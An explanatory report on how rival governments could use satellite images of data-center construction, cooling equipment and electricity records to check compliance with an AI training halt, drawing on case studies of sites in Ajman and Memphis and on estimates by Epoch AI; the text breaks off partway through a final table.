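# Data-center construction and electricity use as signs that a rival has broken an AI training halt

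## What a training halt forbids, and what outsiders can see

A training halt is an agreement, or a pair of matching pledges, under which rival powers stop training artificial intelligence (AI) models beyond a stated limit. Governments might want one if they believed that more capable systems were dangerous and that neither side could safely stop alone. Whether a halt would last depends a good deal on whether each side could tell that the other was keeping it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call for warning signs that are "early and reliable", meaning that cheating would very probably be noticed, and noticed before the cheating state had gained a meaningful advantage.

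A training halt forbids a kind of computation, which takes place inside a building on chips that look the same whatever they are computing. A rival can't see the computation, but it can watch the building, its power lines, generators and cooling plant, and its electricity use. A state that keeps the halt may still want more data centers to answer users' queries or host websites, and those look much like the data centers of a state that is cheating.

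The strength of a sign can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if the rival is breaking the halt divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is keeping the halt. In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is cheating. A cheating rival has a 90% chance of opening a large new data center this year, and an honest one has an 80% chance because it has a growing AI business to serve. The ratio is 1.125, so seeing the new data center should raise the observer's estimate from 10% to about 11%. Wasil and colleagues define reliability only in terms of missed cheating, but with data centers false alarms are probably the larger worry.

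### Training, inference and cloud use

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training searches for good weights by running the model on examples, measuring how far its output falls from the target, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need very fast links because each one depends on the results of the others.

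Inference means using the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the chips process separate queries. Cloud computing is a way of selling computer time rather than a type of calculation. The owner of a data center rents out machines over the network, and the customer decides what to run on them, such as a website, a chatbot or a training run.

The same chips can serve all of these purposes because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Training adds a second pass to work out the adjustments and needs more memory and faster links, but a chip that multiplies quickly is useful for either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt, concludes in its *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements that most chips able to run AI can also train it, so a state whose rival claims to do only inference needs some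 way to check. Some firms now sell chips specialised for inference, however, which would probably train models badly or not at all, though MIRI thinks a determined state might use them anyway. Many other data centers hold ordinary processors that are too weak to matter for now.

Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the scores determine how the weights change. Producing the attempts is inference, so part of the training run is the same activity that a halt would allow.

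A developer can rent cloud capacity in another country to get around checks that depend on where the hardware sits, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out. A satellite photograph of the data center would not show who the tenant is. The US government is already concerned about this kind of access. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese organisations' access to advanced chips through overseas data centers, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

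### The size of a training run

A halt could restrict training in several ways. Wasil and colleagues mention licences for individual runs, and rules on training data or algorithms, but the limit that comes up most often is an amount of computation. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a run is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × time

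The share of peak is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that serves as a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At 40% of peak it delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The formula then gives these running times:

| H100s at work | To reach 10²⁵ FLOP | To reach 10²⁶ FLOP | To reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
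|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Wasil and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. If that pace held from mid-2024, the largest runs would use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026.

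An outsider may be able to estimate the number of chips, and can look up their peak speed if the type of chip is known. The share of peak speed the chips reach and how long the run lasts depend on how the owner uses them. An outside estimate therefore gives the largest run the site could complete if the owner used it for nothing else. The owner of 100,000 H100s could put a tenth of them on a forbidden run, leave the rest answering customers' queries, and pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days.

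The ceiling is still useful because it can rule out sites that are too small. A site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rival can safely ignore it, at least on its own. Evidence about buildings is better for ruling out a breach than for proving one, but it is less reassuring if the other side can link many small sites together or has a large one that nobody has found.

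### From cleared land to a forbidden run

An observer has to establish eight things in turn to go from seeing a construction site to accusing a rival of breaking the halt, and each can be true even if the next is false.

1. Someone has cleared the land. Commercial satellites photograph the ground at resolutions finer than a metre, so this is easy to see. The site may still turn out to be a warehouse.
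2. A shell has gone up. This is just as visible, and a long, low, windowless building narrows the possibilities somewhat.
3. Power has arrived, through a grid connection or through generators on the site. Substations, transmission lines and gas turbines mostly stand in the open, and they cap the electricity that the site can use.
4. Cooling equipment is in place. Much of it sits on the roof or beside the walls, where analysts can count it and estimate the computing capacity behind it. By now the observer can be fairly confident that this is a data center.
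5. The chips are in their racks. This happens indoors. Satellites might catch deliveries, and customs records, payments or an insider might fill in the rest, but the number and type of chips usually remain estimates.
6. The chips are running. Nearly all the electricity that a chip draws ends up as heat, which infrared cameras can pick up, and data from the power grid may show the load, the electricity that the site actually draws.
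7. The chips are training a model. Nothing outside the walls shows this directly.
8. The training has passed the limit. To know this, the observer has to add up the computation that went into one particular model, possibly over months and across several sites.

Electricity use can indicate that a data center's chips are running, but not whether they are training a model, and measuring energy more accurately does not by itself solve this problem. Wasil and colleagues think that an accurate figure for the energy reaching a data center would give a fair approximation of the FLOP completed there, though they expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Even an exact FLOP total would include all the work on the site, permitted or not. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers a much more intrusive arrangement, in which tamper-detecting meters report the energy use of individual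 chips, and concludes that even these meters could not be used to verify what the chips were computing.

MIRI is more hopeful about monitoring from outside. It suggests that verifiers could first sample the work inside a data center to learn which patterns of power draw and network traffic go with innocent use, then monitor from outside. It concedes that indirect methods like this are hard to make robust against deliberate deception. The proposal also starts with a visit, so a state can't use it if its rival refuses access.

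A country that runs AI for many millions of users already has land, buildings, power, cooling and chips in place. It could break the halt by loading different software, and satellites would show no new construction. So neither a freeze nor a boom in building is strong evidence of whether a country is complying.

Partly for such reasons, MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centers. Many data centers do no AI training, while the supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Tracking chips would provide much stronger evidence on the fifth item, but it would not help show what the chips are doing. MIRI also warns that watching only large sites gives a violator a reason to spread a training run over many smaller ones.

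### Three groups of verification methods

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect a violation and group them by whose cooperation each requires. They assume throughout that the other side is hiding something.

Arms-control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for satellites and other ways of watching a state without its cooperation. Wasil and colleagues use the term broadly, to include remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. They also describe a way to evade each method. A state could put a data center underground and pump its heat into a lake, or build it inside a power plant so that its electricity use attracts no notice. It could also buy through shell companies, make chips domestically, and tell very few people about the project.

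Access-dependent methods require the suspected state to let inspectors in. Inspectors could visit data centers to assess their size, chip factories to count production, or AI developers to interview staff and audit the records of training runs. Hardware-dependent methods build the checking into the chips, which would report their own location or send a notification when used for a forbidden purpose.

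The groups depend on one another more than the sorting suggests. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors in a data center would probably need chips that keep activity logs before they could detect an unauthorised training run. Satellite images show roofs and a walk through the halls shows racks and cables, but neither shows what the chips are computing. Experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites disagree about the prospects for logging hardware. Optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think this kind of verification between states is impossible.

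Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for satellite imagery that suggests a more modest use for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, compares images with what governments have told it and uses them to plan inspections. An odd-looking building is then a reason for an inspection. Under a halt that relies on national technical means alone, nobody has the right to inspect the building, so any accusation has to rest on the image alone.

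### Where the United States and China stand

As of December 2026, no training halt between states is in force, and nothing Washington and Beijing have announced would limit training. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September, within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. By mid-November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave November 27 as the date of the next round in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but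 it is unclear whether the delegations met that day. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected the November talks to cover how to grade risks, how to report incidents and a wider international setting for AI governance, but it did not mention a cap on training.

The closest thing to a commitment on conduct came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has said he opposes any rule that would "control or stifle" the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an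 arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

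## Ajman and Colossus: reading two data centers from above

No AI training halt is in force, so nobody has yet had to verify one with satellite images. But analysts have practiced on commercial data centers, where they can compare an image with what the owner, the power company or a regulator has published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) covers two such sites. Its author, Christina Krawec, previously worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Department of Defense, according to the federation. She followed the company Khazna's construction of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and identified the equipment at Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI runs one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips.

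Krawec used electro-optical images, which are photographs taken from orbit in visible and near-infrared light. To identify equipment, she needs pixels no more than 50 centimetres across. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but their ten-metre pixels show little besides cleared ground. She considers only very large sites, with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW, millions of watts), because smaller data centers can fit into ordinary buildings. She already knew where to look in both cases, and she doubts that anyone could find a data center from images alone.

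### Construction at Ajman

Khazna planned a building of 100,000 square metres with 20 data halls of 5 MW each, for a total of 100 MW. That is large enough to matter under a halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100 MW would run about 83,000 H100s, which could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks if they did nothing else.

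Khazna made public claims about its progress, and Krawec set them against dated images:

| Date of image | What it shows | What Khazna said around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two construction yards and some white storage units | Nothing yet about this location |
| 14 October 2024 | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground | 15 October: the project has "broken ground" and will operate by the third quarter of 2025 |
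| 16 November 2024 | The dark line turns out to be the start of a paved road | |
| 3 April 2025 | Unfinished foundations, with bare earth to the east | 21 April: the "steel structures" are complete, and the first phase is due in December 2026 |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, on top of a dark foundation layer | |
| 22 August 2025 | Metal framing over much of the building, with the eastern end still bare | |
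| 13 November 2025 | A roof well on its way | |

The images support Khazna's claim about the groundbreaking but contradict its claim that the steel was finished, although the evidence is a little weaker than Krawec first suggests. She concludes from an image taken on 3 April that the steel could not have been finished then, but Khazna made its claim 18 days later, and builders can do a lot in that time. The images taken after the claim are more convincing. On 22 August, four months after the press release, the frame was at best nearing completion and part of the foundation was still exposed. Krawec allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", in which case the claim was vague rather than false.

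The schedule also slipped. In October 2024 Khazna promised that the site would be operating within a year and complete within 15 months. This was ambitious, since Krawec gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. The later date of December 2026 covers only an "initial project phase". It is 26 months after the groundbreaking, which fits both the industry norm and the pace visible from above.

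A rival that had relied on the announcements would have expected the new capacity more than a year too early. Under a halt, satellite images would have reassured it by showing that the data center it feared was still a concrete slab. But Ajman is an easier case than a secret breach. Khazna named the site and had commercial reasons to exaggerate its progress. A government preparing a breach would play its progress down or say nothing, and might choose a building that is harder to interpret from above.

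### The eight stages of construction

From Ajman, Krawec draws a sequence that an analyst can follow at other sites:

1. Site clearing. At Ajman, even the free ten-metre images caught this.
2. Data hall planning, when the layout of the halls starts to appear on the ground.
3. Foundation work. With no roof yet in the way, an analyst may be able to see where the rows of racks will stand and estimate how many the hall will hold.
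4. Steel framing.
5. Roofing, which ends the view of the interior.
6. Cladding, when the outer walls go on.
7. Installation of ventilation, substations and cooling. This gives the best evidence of how much electricity the site will be able to use.
8. Commissioning, when the operator tests the systems and brings them into service.

The sequence gives a rival some warning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, has watched many American sites in this way. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the time from the start of construction to a capacity of one gigawatt (1,000 MW) at 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time rests on xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site. If a state began building a site of that size on the day it decided to cheat, the site would probably be visible for a year before the state could use its full capacity. Large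 sites open in stages, however, so the state could start using the first finished buildings sooner.

The warning applies only to new buildings. Krawec found satellite images much better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished data center changes so little on the outside. Cars in the car park show only that staff have come to work. Even new building activity is ambiguous. A year after Colossus went into service, she saw one lot at the site that xAI was probably using for storage or construction.

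### Telling the equipment apart at Colossus

Colossus was already running when Krawec studied it, so she used it to show what a finished site looks like. The main hall has a large footprint and a flat, white, reflective roof, but a big warehouse looks similar. Trucks and loading bays around the edges with no other equipment suggest a warehouse, while the machinery listed below suggests a data center.

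| Equipment | What it does | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Changes the voltage of electricity from the grid and distributes it | A flat grey lot with thin steel frames, boxy transformers and metal bars |
| Gas turbine | Generates main power on the site | Exhaust stacks that appear as circles, square grey air filters, and units in rows that face the same way |
| Backup generator | Supplies power if the main source fails | Small, pale, container-like rectangles in rows near the hall, without fans |
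| Cooling tower | Releases heat into the atmosphere | A large block with a row of big round fans, each several feet across |
| Air-cooled chiller | Removes heat by blowing air over coils of refrigerant | A smaller box with many small fans on top |

Backup generators and chillers are both long boxes in tidy rows, but chillers can be identified by their fans. Chillers have many small fans, which are clear only in images with pixels finer than about 30 centimetres, while cooling towers have a few large ones. Colossus is unusual in having both chillers and cooling towers.

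None of these signs is reliable on its own. Some sites have no turbines because their power comes from a plant many kilometres away. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors. A substation next to the fence may serve the factory on the other side. In hot, dry countries the substation may be inside a building, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that in China, too, substations are often roofed, with only the cables visible. Epoch AI therefore looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation before concluding that a large building is an AI data center.

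### Three substations

The size of a data center's substations gives a rough idea of how much power it can draw from the grid. Krawec found three substations at Colossus. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published an annotated satellite image that labeled the small one in the northeast as 8 MW and a future one in the northwest as 150 MW. The third, in the southeast, covers roughly the same area as the northwest one, so Krawec inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

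The utility's figures total 300 MW, close to the 308 MW estimated from the image. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 8 MW through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one. It expected to supply another 150 MW that autumn through a substation then under construction.

This is a limited test of satellite imagery. Krawec could infer a capacity of 150 MW for the third substation only because the utility had already given that figure for the one next to it. She showed that an analyst with one reliable figure can extend it to similar equipment nearby. An analyst studying a rival state would have to get that figure from somewhere else, such as a substation of the same design whose capacity is public.

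### The turbines and the rule they may have broken

Outsiders also checked xAI's conduct at Colossus from the air. The company supplemented its grid power with gas turbines, each about the size of a bus. On 31 March 2025, a photographer working for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, flew over the site and took pictures showing 35 turbines. Public complaints followed, and xAI began to remove some of the turbines. Krawec counted 12 in a satellite image from 19 October 2025, by which time xAI had permission to run 15.

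The photographs came from an aircraft, but Krawec thinks satellite images would have been enough. The check needed no access to the site and no knowledge of what the computers were doing. Anyone with the photographs could repeat the count. If two states agreed to limit the number of turbines or cooling towers at a declared site, each could check the other's count in the same way.

Establishing which rule applied was harder than counting the turbines. Krawec writes that xAI had received permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the 35 were a clear violation. The permit seems to have come later. According to Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*, the county health department issued the permit for 15 in July 2025, after xAI had run as many as 35 for months, so there was apparently no limit of 15 to exceed when the aircraft flew over. xAI was relying on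 a local rule that let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit, as TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* explains. Its critics thought it needed permits from the first day, so both sides could accept the count of 35 and still disagree about whether xAI had done anything wrong.

Getting an answer took most of a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed against the permit and the county's handling of the turbines. According to the timeline in the Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a local board heard the case for seven hours on 15 December 2025 and dismissed it as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to settle. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear that even portable or temporary turbines require permits. The Center dates this to 9 January, while International Business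 Times UK's *xAI's Colossus 2 AI Goes Gigawatt‑Scale* dates the final rule to 15 January.

By then the dispute had moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had set up more turbines to power Colossus 2. It installed 27 of them between August and December 2025 without an air permit, according to the legal complaint published by Earthjustice, another environmental law group. The Southern Environmental Law Center records that the public first learned of them in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. The turbines stood in the open and were as easy to count as those in Memphis, but apparently nobody outside the company counted them for some time. Wittenberg (2026) reports in *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power* that xAI still held that such turbines need no permit unless they run for a year. According to Earthjustice, later thermal drone footage showed turbines running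 nearly two weeks after the EPA's ruling, so in this case outsiders could tell working turbines from idle ones.

Mississippi then gave an xAI affiliate a permit for 41 turbines. Opponents appealed on 9 April 2026, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026). Five days later the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued over the 27 turbines, seeking up to $124,400 in penalties per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026).

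This confusion arose under one country's laws, with courts and regulators to sort it out, so two rival governments should expect more of it. They would need to agree in advance on whether temporary equipment counts and which power plant belongs to which data center. The plant in Southaven, for example, serves computers in another state.

### From fans to chips

Turbines and substations show how electricity reaches a site. Epoch AI usually starts from the other end, with the equipment that carries the heat away. An owner who has spent billions of dollars on chips can't let them overheat, so the cooling equipment has to be roughly in proportion to the computers. The estimate has five steps:

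1. Identify the type of cooling, such as air-cooled chillers or cooling towers.
2. Count the units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans and the floor area that the units take up.
3. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relate these visible features to cooling capacity. Multiplying by the number of units gives the total for the site.
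4. Convert the heat into IT power, the electricity available to the computers. Power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so Epoch AI divides the cooling capacity by an allowance for them.
5. Convert IT power into a number of chips by dividing it by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network.

In symbols, or nearly so:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

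number of chips = IT power ÷ power needed per chip

A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a best case for the first three steps. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit for the building, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The usual industry conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons a minute, which gives 211.7 MW, within 1% of Epoch AI's estimate.

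The estimate for Colossus is much rougher. Krawec reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave between 200 and 500 MW for the site, against a published capacity of about 300 MW. Epoch AI assumes by default that total power at peak is 1.4 times IT power, or 1.2 times at the largest cloud companies. The table below completes the calculation from the Colossus power figures. It uses the 1.4 ratio, treats every chip as an H100 drawing 1.2 kilowatts, and assumes as before that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed.

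| | Low estimate | Published capacity | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the whole site | 200 MW | 300 MW | 500 MW |
| IT power | 143 MW | 214 MW | 357 MW |
| H100s it could run | 119,000 | 179,000 | 298,000 |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 days | 16 days | 10 days |

xAI's own figure of 200,000 chips falls within the range. The high estimate is two and a half times the low one, which would be a serious problem for an electricity company planning a new line. For an observer of a training halt it hardly matters. At either end, Colossus could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a month.

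Epoch AI now expects an estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, a narrower margin of error than it gave before. If the true value were 300 MW, four out of five estimates would fall between 214 and 420 MW. Cooling product specifications leave room for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could compare the cooling model's estimate with another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure.

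These comparisons probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Epoch AI discloses that the largest error was higher at first and that it then adjusted the model, partly using the same reference data. A fairer test would use new sites. Krawec's endorsement isn't fully independent either, since she helped annotate the images for Epoch AI's database, as she acknowledges.

The margin also holds only if the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI caught the mistake because the estimate was absurd, but it might have missed an error that gave a more plausible figure. The model can't handle Amazon's standard building because it has no obvious fans outside,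 yet the building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter.

For important sites, Epoch AI reduces the risk by collecting several kinds of evidence. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, it had six sources for the power of each building, including company reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Much of this depends on disclosure in the United States, where local governments publish permits, suppliers describe their projects, and Musk posts about his data centers. An analyst studying a secretive state would often have only the images.

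### What Heim and Pilz doubted

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips there are, what type they are and how much power they use. Krawec concedes that satellite images can't show chips or anything else indoors, but she argues that they can still verify visible equipment and construction progress independently of the owner, and can support broad estimates of capacity.

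This claim is narrower than the one Heim and Pilz attacked, so both positions can be right. Epoch AI's results since then weaken the objection about power. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is useful, although it is an estimate of the most power a site can use. The actual load remains unknown, because analysts can count the fans on a cooling tower in an ordinary photograph but can't see how fast they are turning.

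The objection has held up better for chips. Epoch AI sometimes learns the chip type from the company. Otherwise, it infers the type from its records of which companies own which chips, assuming that chips go into service about three months after sale. It then works out the number of chips from the type. None of this comes from the image. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so mistaking a chip for one two years newer would inflate the estimate of computing power by a factor of about 2.6. That error is larger than the cooling model's usual error, and it is more likely in a country that hides its chip purchases or makes its own chips.

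Sources also disagree about whether cooling would reveal a disguised data center. Wasil and colleagues expected that advanced commercial satellites could identify specialised cooling units. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more doubtful, saying that the newest AI chips may need distinctive liquid cooling, but that some H100s are air-cooled and a state could probably hide the difference fairly easily. Epoch AI's record can't settle this, because the companies it studies are mostly not trying to disguise their sites, so its margin of error applies to undisguised data centers.

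Contracts between AI developers and data-center owners are often secret, so Epoch AI can't always tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. Epoch AI estimates that the whole Omaha site has an IT power of 237 MW and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s. It lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user, but marks the user as speculative.

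## The search for undeclared data centers

Krawec knew the locations of both data centers she studied before she looked at any images. A state that secretly breaks a training halt won't publish its data center's address, so its rival would have to find one building among all those in the country. If the halt required both sides to report their data centers, any site that its owner left off the list would be an undeclared data center, whether or not the rules treat the omission itself as a breach.

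Satellite images are easy to obtain. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT*, the record of a small 2025 trial of intelligence-gathering from public sources, gives a price of $8 per square kilometre for high-quality commercial images. One complete set of images of China would cost about $77 million at that price, or $144 million at the lowest price Krawec quotes, and the US government could afford either. The trial located OpenAI's Stargate site, which was an easy task because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already posted photographs and mentioned that it was in Abilene, Texas. Even so, the record concludes that satellite images are most useful for confirming clues from other sources, which is close to Krawec's view.

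In *How to Catch a GPU*, a wider study of enforcement for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) try to determine how small a site would have to be for a rival to miss it. They expect inspectors to be able to control known chips even under a very low limit on training, as a last resort by cutting power to the whole facility. They also expect governments to be able to track new chips, since so few factories make them. Enforcement is weakest against hidden chips, because a lower limit makes smaller sites worth hiding, and these look more like ordinary buildings. If governments tracked every new chip, however, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement.

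### Cooling equipment at three sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. They assume about one kilowatt per chip, slightly less than the figure used above for Ajman, and ask what cooling equipment sites of different sizes would need.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
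| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Mostly at much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Units of this kind serve 43% of US commercial buildings |

The 10 MW site would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket, but its cooling towers would be unusual for a building that small. In a US government survey, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

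The survey supports this argument less well than it first seems to, because it also found central chillers on only 3% of commercial buildings. By this measure, the equipment at the 1 MW site is about as unusual as a tower on a smaller building. The 10 MW site probably stands out because it has so much cooling for such a small building, which the survey figures don't measure. Some large sites, such as those with Amazon's standard building, also have no visible towers.

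Koopmanschap and Barten also rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records at each size. If nobody is hiding the site, all three methods work at 100,000 H100-equivalents and none works at 100. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they photograph only the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace. Getting electricity records requires help from the local utility. A steady load of 10 MW would show up in them, but so would smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 MW.

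Infrared images might help a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips never stop running. A factory that works round the clock could presumably look similar.

### Clymer's classifier

The 10 MW figure comes from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that identifies which satellite images show data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center in the sample with a capacity above 10 MW and missed every one below. The four it missed had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

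The sample seems to have included no sites between 3.2 MW and 10 MW. The results would therefore fit a detection limit of 4 MW as well as one of 10 MW, and the true limit could be lower than the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use.

A perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret without the number of sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't give. If there were 20, a classifier that misses 14% of large data centers on average would still find them all about one time in twenty, so the test couldn't rule out a miss rate that high. With 100 sites, by the same standard, it could rule out miss rates above about 3%.

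The larger gap is the unreported false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly labels as data centers. A program that flagged every building with a lot of cooling equipment might also find 100% of the large data centers, but it would be nearly useless for a search.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, though it can't show that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in public research. The argument seems right about smaller sites but a little too optimistic about large ones, because recognising a data center in a test sample is much easier than finding one in a whole country, where there are far more other buildings to rule out.

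### False alarms in a wide search

An invented example shows how much the false-positive rate matters. A country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, five of which are hidden data centers above 10 MW. A classifier flags all five but also wrongly flags some of the others.

| Innocent buildings wrongly flagged | False alarms | Hidden data centers among flagged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
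| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 3 |

With a 1% false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio is 100. A flag from the classifier would be strong evidence that a building was a hidden data center if an observer already had good reason to suspect it, but it is weak evidence in a nationwide search, where each building starts with only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being one. For a third of the flagged buildings to be hidden data centers, the classifier could wrongly flag only one ordinary building in 10,000.

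Based on the US survey, a cruder test that flagged every commercial building of up to 18,500 square metres with a cooling tower would flag about 30,000 of every million buildings checked. Somebody would have to look at each one, though a trained analyst could quickly dismiss the many that have small rooftop units.

Real data centers also add to the list. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, note that the count above 10 MW is probably too low because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites, and building since then has presumably raised it. The observer could cross off the declared sites, but if the halt required states to declare only AI data centers, all the others would remain on the list. According to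 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centers from other data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest screening buildings by satellite first and then checking electricity records. They treat the two methods as independent, since a building that looks normal may draw an odd amount of power. If each method wrongly flagged 1% of innocent buildings and their errors were unrelated, the second check would cut the 1,000 false alarms in the example to 10. But the errors are probably related, so more than 10 would probably remain. A chemical plant, for instance, may have big cooling towers because it uses a lot of energy day and night, so both methods could wrongly flag it.

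The value of the remaining names also depends on how they can be followed up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could visit 15 buildings in a few weeks, and little harm would be done if 14 of them turned out to be dairies, but a thousand visits would be far less practical.

### What a hidden 10 MW site could do

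Whether a rival needs to find a site this small depends on the halt's limit. The table below assumes, as before, that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed and do no other work.

| H100-equivalents | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP | To reach 10²⁵ FLOP | To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 7.9 years | about 400 years |
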